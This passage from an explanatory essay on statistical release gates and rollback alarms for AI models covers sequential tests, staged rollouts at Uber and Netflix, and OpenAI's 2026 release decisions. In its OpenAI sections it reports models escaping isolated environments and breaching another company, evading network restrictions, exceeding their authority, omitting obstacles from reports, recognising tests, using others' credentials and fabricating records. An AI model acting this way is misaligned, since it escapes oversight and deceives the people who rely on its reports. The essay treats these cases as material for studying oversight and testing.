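However, this guarantee is weaker than a release decision needs. It limits each risk on average over possible calibration sets, and the method is designed to use nearly the whole budget, so the true risk with a particular set may well be above the target. In the two-filter example that Joshi and colleagues give, the budgets limit the burden of refusing or regenerating responses, not the harm from responses that pass the filters.

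### When to roll a model back

After general release, the developer monitors a sample of responses and withdraws the model if an alarm signals that it is unsafe. The alarm's null hypothesis is usually that all limits hold, so α now bounds the probability of withdrawing a model that meets them. The averaged alarm described for joint tests can be used here. With three dimensions, it needs about 198 graded responses to detect a model that fails 10% of the time in one of them.

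The harm done before the alarm depends on how many responses the developer grades. Suppose the model serves 3 million responses a day and graders check 200. The alarm takes about a day, during which the model produces 300,000 failures. In a release to 1% of users, the model would produce 3,000 failures in the same time.

Reversing the null also reverses the burden of proof, so a rollback test cannot replace the gates. Schultzberg and colleagues simulated an experiment designed for 80% power, with metrics that had deteriorated exactly to the permitted margin. The test that required evidence of acceptable performance wrongly passed a metric 5% of the time, while the test that looked for significant deterioration missed the deterioration 27% of the time.

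A developer can make the alarm more sensitive by testing against the acceptable level instead of the limit. The score is then the likelihood ratio of a 5% failure rate to a 1% one, and a model at or below 1% still has at most a 5% chance of being rolled back. In one dimension, a model with a 10% failure rate triggers this alarm after about 24 items instead of 145. A model at 5% triggers it after about 73 items, but would probably never trigger the alarm set at the limit. However, the developer will eventually withdraw some models in the indifference zone, including any with a failure rate above about 2.5%.

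Both alarms are designed to detect a model that has been unsafe since monitoring began. A model can also become unsafe later, for instance when attackers discover a new technique. Suppose its failure rate is 1% for the first 1,000 items and 10% afterwards. By then, the logarithm of the score against the 5% limit has fallen to about −47. The score takes about 2,400 more items to reach the threshold, because it must first make up for the decline during the safe period.

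Change detection solves this by discarding old evidence. In the CUSUM method, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, the score returns to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so a long run of good results does not delay the detection of a later rise. But such a test will eventually raise a false alarm by chance, so the developer cannot bound the probability of ever having one and instead chooses an average time between false alarms. A threshold of 10,000 guarantees an average of at least 10,000 items between false alarms, and the test then detects a rise to 10% within about 446 items on average.

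### Staged rollouts at Uber and Netflix

Software companies have used sequential tests in staged releases for years. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system at Uber. In the paper's example, a new feature goes to 1% of users, then 5%, 20%, 50% and 100%, with a day at each stage. Until the last stage, an equally large control group keeps the old version. A variant of the SPRT compares the groups continuously and raises an alarm if a metric differs significantly.

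Zhao and colleagues stress that the absence of an alarm does not show that a feature is sound, because there may not yet be enough data. They therefore use a separate rule to decide how quickly to expand the release, and they describe three options. The simplest follows a timetable. Another exposes enough users to detect a given deterioration. The third sets an exposure budget, which requires that the probability of having lost more than C successful outcomes, such as orders, because of the feature not exceed R.

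Suppose C is 1,000 orders and R is 10%. If the estimated effect is zero and its uncertainty (standard deviation) is 1 percentage point, the rule allows about 78,000 users. When more data reduce the uncertainty to 0.25 points, it allows about 312,000. Access grows as the evidence improves, and no one has to fix the stages in advance.

Uber's team tested the rules on real data by adding an artificial deterioration of about 5%. The exposure rule detected it after 44 hours on average and exceeded the permitted loss in 12% of runs, close to its 10% target. A fast timetable took 52 hours and exceeded the permitted loss in 22% of runs, while a slower one took 58 hours and exceeded it in 12%. The exposure rule relies on a Bayesian estimate, so its performance depends on the starting assumptions, and the team chose deliberately pessimistic ones.

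Releasing the feature to all users, the final step, requires enough data to detect a deterioration of a preset size. The power was 90% in these experiments, so a feature that is worse by exactly that amount could still pass about 10% of the time. With several metrics, the exposure rule uses the smallest number of users that any metric allows, which suits a release decision with several risk limits.

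Netflix first releases new software to a small random group of users, in a canary test. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) compare the whole distribution of each metric in this group with that of a control group, because an average can hide serious problems. For example, if a change makes videos start slightly faster for most people but much more slowly for people with poor connections, the average delay may stay the same.

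The test found an increase in start-up delays after about 65 seconds, with the probability of a false alarm held to 1%. In another case, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that prevented playback on some devices. The previous method, which used fixed sample sizes, would have needed 30 minutes or more.

Netflix also has a rule for accepting new software. The test ends when a confidence band shows that the two distributions differ by less than a chosen tolerance everywhere. This puts the burden of proof on the new version, as a release gate should. Meeting this rule takes much more data than detecting a serious fault. By Lindon and colleagues' formula, a tolerance of 5 percentage points could require about 58,000 observations in each group.

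Both systems compare a new version with the current one, so they can miss a slow decline over many releases. But if users start making harder requests during the test, both versions receive them, so the change does not look like a fault in the new version.

The best sequential test for a stage depends partly on whether the stage's length is known in advance. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* compares group sequential tests, which need a planned maximum sample size, with tests that allow unlimited checking. With 14 checks and a correctly planned sample, the group sequential tests detected a real effect in 90% to 93% of simulated experiments, compared with 67% to 72% for the unlimited-checking tests. But when the sample was larger than planned, the group sequential tests' false-positive rate rose from 5% to 7% or 8%. They therefore work well for a gate with a fixed number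 of items but are poorly suited to open-ended monitoring.

### A gate with fixed thresholds

Some release gates for AI systems check several dimensions but use no statistical test. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes one for a marketing assistant built from several AI agents. After every code change, the gate runs a bank of test questions and returns PROMOTE if every dimension meets its threshold, ROLLBACK if any dimension falls below 70% of its threshold, and HOLD otherwise. A HOLD sends the build to engineers, much as AgentAssay does with inconclusive results.

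| Dimension | Required for PROMOTE | ROLLBACK below |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 80% | 56% |
| Keeping context over several turns | 90% | 63% |
| Safety tests passed | 95% | 66.5% |
| Answers citing evidence where required | 80% | 56% |
| Response time (95th percentile) | Under 15 seconds | Not clearly defined |

The all-limits rule and the middle verdict are both sensible, but the gate compares observed percentages with the thresholds without allowing for chance. With 50 safety tests, a system that fails exactly 5% in the long run would meet the safety threshold 54% of the time, and one that fails 10% would meet it 11% of the time. Every code change triggers another run, and over five runs the first system would have a 98% chance of meeting the threshold at least once.

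The number of questions also varied from 13 to 133, while the thresholds stayed the same. A score of 95% on a handful of safety questions is much weaker evidence than the same score on a hundred. The failure rate being measured changed with the question bank, which makes it hard to compare one version with the next. The rollback threshold for safety is so low that a system that failed 30% of its safety tests would receive only a HOLD.

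In 38 runs over four weeks, the gate returned 36 PROMOTE verdicts and two ROLLBACKs, both because only 50% of the relevant answers cited evidence. No other dimension changed a verdict, so the study offers little evidence about whether the other thresholds are set correctly. The study counts a failure as severe if it crosses the gate's rollback threshold, so its finding of no severe failures among the promoted builds was true by definition.

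Two people also judged 60 individual responses without seeing the automatic verdicts. They agreed with the system on 67% and 63% of them, and for the second person this was no better than chance. Part of the disagreement arose because the system had rejected 16 responses for being too slow, and the raters could not see response times. But a language model judge also rejected nine of the 40 responses the system had accepted, for reasons such as invented product features.

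A developer could keep the three verdicts and give them error bounds. PROMOTE would mean the model has passed a separate sequential test in every dimension, at the α left for that attempt. ROLLBACK would mean the alarm score has reached its threshold, and HOLD would mean neither has happened yet. Even with no failures, the first version would need 85 items in each dimension before promotion, so a run of 13 questions could not be enough.

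## How AI developers' release gates handle several risks

Maiorano's thresholds are numbers without error bounds, whereas the companies that build the most capable AI models mostly describe theirs in words. They publish them in frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how a company will identify, measure and limit the most serious risks from its models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve of these policies and found that the thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition to define them.

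Under such a policy, the company judges what a model can do and, if a capability is dangerous, whether the safeguards are strong enough. Several decisions OpenAI made in the second half of 2026 show how this works with more than one risk.

### OpenAI's thresholds and stages

OpenAI's main policy is the Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three tracked capability categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to advance AI research). A model reaches the High level in a category if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical level if it could open unprecedented ones. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development.

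Reaching one threshold in one category triggers these duties, even if the model rates low in the others. In that respect the framework resembles the all-limits rule. But the developer in the running example blocks a model that exceeds a limit, whereas OpenAI may release a model at either level once it considers the safeguards sufficient.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, with oversight from a board committee. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase. A standard that depends on competitors can drift, as can Spotify's margins, which are set relative to the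 current product. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. In it, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An estimated probability could serve as a release criterion if it had a stated maximum.

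The thresholds operate within a series of stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes research in isolated computing environments, then internal deployment to staff, then external deployment. To advance, a model needs a safety review, in which reviewers consider whether all the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and its level of access. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring in the research stage, because that is when it is least certain that the model will behave as intended. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Reviewers therefore judge whether the protections are sufficient, whereas the staged design described earlier used an error budget.

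Internal stages need their own gates because serious failures can happen there. In the summer of 2026, two models under test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and breached another AI company, Hugging Face. In a separate case, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed, while a limited group of staff was using it, in ways the existing pre-deployment tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and restored limited access. Running the old tests on more items would not have caught these failures, because they were of a different kind.

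The speed of a rollback matters too. On 20 September, a model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours later. OpenAI has since built a control that can halt further output from research models within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report.

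### Four release decisions

| Model | Finding | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Paused internal work, then released the model and restricted its full cyber capabilities |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse than its predecessor at staying within its authority and reporting its actions | Cancelled the release |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Critical in cybersecurity | Gave access to selected security teams |
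| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry; only Astra High in self-improvement | Released both with stronger safeguards |

OpenAI took about a month to decide how to rate GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities; it had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra until the work met stricter security controls. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary. In early September, the company confirmed the Critical rating, saying that with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown vulnerabilities and develop attacks on secure systems without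 human help. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but never did. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, and for how it told users about its work. It was better than earlier models at persisting with difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between the two. OpenAI did not let that improvement offset the other results, so here too it applied something like the all-limits rule.

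Both problems that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra fall outside the three tracked categories. A model must therefore meet more conditions to pass OpenAI's gate than the main thresholds suggest, and some of these conditions concern how it behaves rather than what it can do. A tester can count how often a model exceeds its authority, so this kind of behaviour fits the running example well. Jain called the bar "extremely high" but gave no number.

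The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hopes to train more models from the same base. Each would be another attempt to pass the release gate, and repeated attempts call for a stricter standard.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol seven weeks after the cancellation. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with them, assesses each tracked category separately. According to the card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely "to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work. The two regressions may have differed greatly in size, but without a stated limit, readers cannot check why only one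 stopped a release.

The contrast with GPT-6 Cyber is also hard to judge. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that OpenAI restricted this model to vetted security teams because of its risks, and two weeks later began selling models with comparable capabilities to the public. The guardrails against cyberattacks in the public versions of OpenAI's models explain part of the difference. Whether a guarded model for everybody is safer than a less guarded one for a few depends largely on how often the guardrails fail, a rate that a developer can test against a limit.

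### What "cannot rule out" does to the burden of proof

When a developer adds safeguards because it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, it in effect treats "the model has this capability" as the null hypothesis. As in the running example, the burden of proof is on showing that the model is safe.

Demonstrating a capability is much easier than ruling one out. The UK AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model, tested without the public version's cyber guardrails, broke into the network on all 12 attempts. If the attempts were independent, this shows with 95% confidence that its success rate is at least 78%. Twelve failures would have shown only that the rate was below about 22%.

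AISI would need 29 failures in a row to lower that ceiling to 10%, which would cost about $4,900 at the median of $168 per run. Even a 10% success rate would be worrying, because an attacker who can try ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Failures may also mean only that the testers have not found the best way to use the model, and AISI describes its results as minimum capabilities.

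No finite test rules out a capability with certainty, so a rule that requires "ruling out" a capability needs to state a level of confidence. A developer who demands 99.9% confidence will treat almost every strong model as Critical, while one who accepts 60% will do so much less often. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, argues that the framework is a weak commitment because it doesn't specify this level. It also objects that the framework hardly describes the tests.

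Nor does this burden of proof automatically extend to the safeguards. Suppose a model has a dangerous capability and its safeguards are inadequate. It can still reach the public in two ways: the developer may wrongly rule out the capability, or may recognise it and wrongly accept the safeguards. If each mistake has a probability of 5%, the chance of a false release is

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.05 = 9.75\%.$$

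To keep the chance of false release below 5%, the developer has to divide α between the two judgements, for example 2.5% for each. As with the separate tests, the developer doesn't need to divide α further among the three tracked categories.

The phrase "sufficiently minimize" also doesn't specify the null hypothesis for the safeguards. OpenAI could treat them as adequate until an attempt to get around them succeeds, or as inadequate until tests show that the remaining risk is small.

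### What the frameworks leave open

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 51%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
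|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The second row matters most for a release test because it covers how much risk a company accepts. A company that copied the best practice would still score only 28% on that row. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, which Stelling and colleagues take to mean the greatest risk it will accept, stated as the probability and severity of harm.

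In their preferred scheme, a company derives pairs of thresholds from this tolerance. If a measure of danger reaches the first threshold, a measure of the safeguards has to reach the second. For example, once a model reaches a given score on a hacking test, the company could require that attempts to bypass a filter succeed less than 1% of the time. Each requirement can have its own sequential test, and the model has to pass them all.

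They also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" when describing important steps like pausing development. Several companies measured risk relative to competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry. Some frameworks had become less specific over time without a clear explanation.

The scores measure whether a commitment appears in the document, which may differ from what the company does. They also predate the 2026 decisions. In Jain's account, OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra without any published numerical trigger, so a vague policy can still lead to a strict decision, but no one can use it to predict the next decision.

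### Whether a gate should have an error rate

In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI gives the best argument for relying on judgement. Nobody can put a model in every possible situation, so the company combines several kinds of evidence. Fixed tests let it compare models on known failures, but models increasingly recognise them as tests. Monitoring real work covers more situations, but it misses some misbehaviour, and rare failures may take a long time to appear. OpenAI also gives AI agents considerable computing power to search for failures. These agents have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task and making up replacement records without telling the user.

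A single discovery like that may be a good reason to stop a release, whatever the average failure rate. It comes from a deliberate search, so it does not fit into a likelihood ratio designed for randomly drawn items. A reviewer also has no agreed formula for weighing it against monitoring data and expert opinion, so attaching a 5% error rate to the reviewer's verdict would make a guess look like a measurement.

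However, OpenAI's post gives no failure-rate limit, error probability, sample size or rule for when testing may stop. It also does not mention a sequential test like the ones Uber and Netflix use for software. Using more kinds of evidence makes a release decision better informed, but without these details outsiders cannot tell how often the process would pass an unsafe model, and OpenAI may not know either.

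Much of a safety case consists of rates, and a developer can set limits on these without basing the whole decision on them. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber stayed within its permitted bounds 99.93% of the time on one test, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, so the failure rate fell from 5.51% to 0.07%.

The percentage alone does not show how strong the evidence is. If it came from one violation in 1,430 independent runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.33%, with 95% confidence. If it came from ten violations in 14,300 runs, the upper bound would be 0.12%. With a limit of 0.2%, only the larger sample would justify a pass. Readers can make this comparison if the developer publishes the limit and the number of runs. The experts can still block the model for other reasons.

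### How long outsiders have to test

Independent testers often get little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the dates from developers' and testers' reports. AISI received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in September 2025, which Anthropic called "fairly short notice". AISI tested Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days and had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

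A compulsory minimum period would help, especially with work that people have to do one step at a time, such as adapting an attack to a model's answers. Automated tests depend less on how long the period is. At the median of 15 hours per run, the 29 runs needed to bring the ceiling down to 10% in the hacking example would take about 18 days one after another, but less than a day if AISI ran them all at once. A minimum period therefore gives testers time to collect evidence, but a minimum number of items would ensure that they collect it.

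A waiting period can only postpone a release, so it does not weaken a sequential test's error bound. Testers can use the extra days to check for risks that the written items do not cover.

However, delaying public release does not address risks at earlier stages. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back public release unless the developer also delays development and internal use. Its examples include Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from the public for four months when the post appeared. OpenAI's Hugging Face breach and its September network escape both happened during testing or training, so a minimum period before public release would not have prevented them.

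### What outside assessors can find out

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for holding the model back but argues that a private company should not be responsible for such decisions. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, leaves companies to design their own practices and gives government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that California still has to decide, among other things, how much detail to require in safety frameworks. Verification would be much easier if companies had to specify a limit, an error rate and a sample size wherever they rely on a measured rate.

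In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether safeguards would detect it. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

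METR's task includes finding misbehaviour that existing tests and monitors missed. Its findings could give a rough estimate of how many failures the monitors catch. A developer needs that figure to correct for scoring errors.

The assessors have less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

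Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but objects that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A further assessment by Transluce, intended for early 2027, would come closest to examining the release gate, since it would include information on how test results influence release decisions.

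An assessor could also measure a gate's false release rate directly by submitting models known to be unsafe. If the gate blocked all 59 of 59 such models, the assessor could conclude with 95% confidence that it passes fewer than 5% of models like them. No one has 59 unsafe frontier models, but a developer could train smaller models with deliberate faults and mix them with sound ones, without telling the expert reviewers which were which. This would test the reviewers' judgement as well as the automated scores, though the result would apply to real models only as far as the planted faults resembled real ones.
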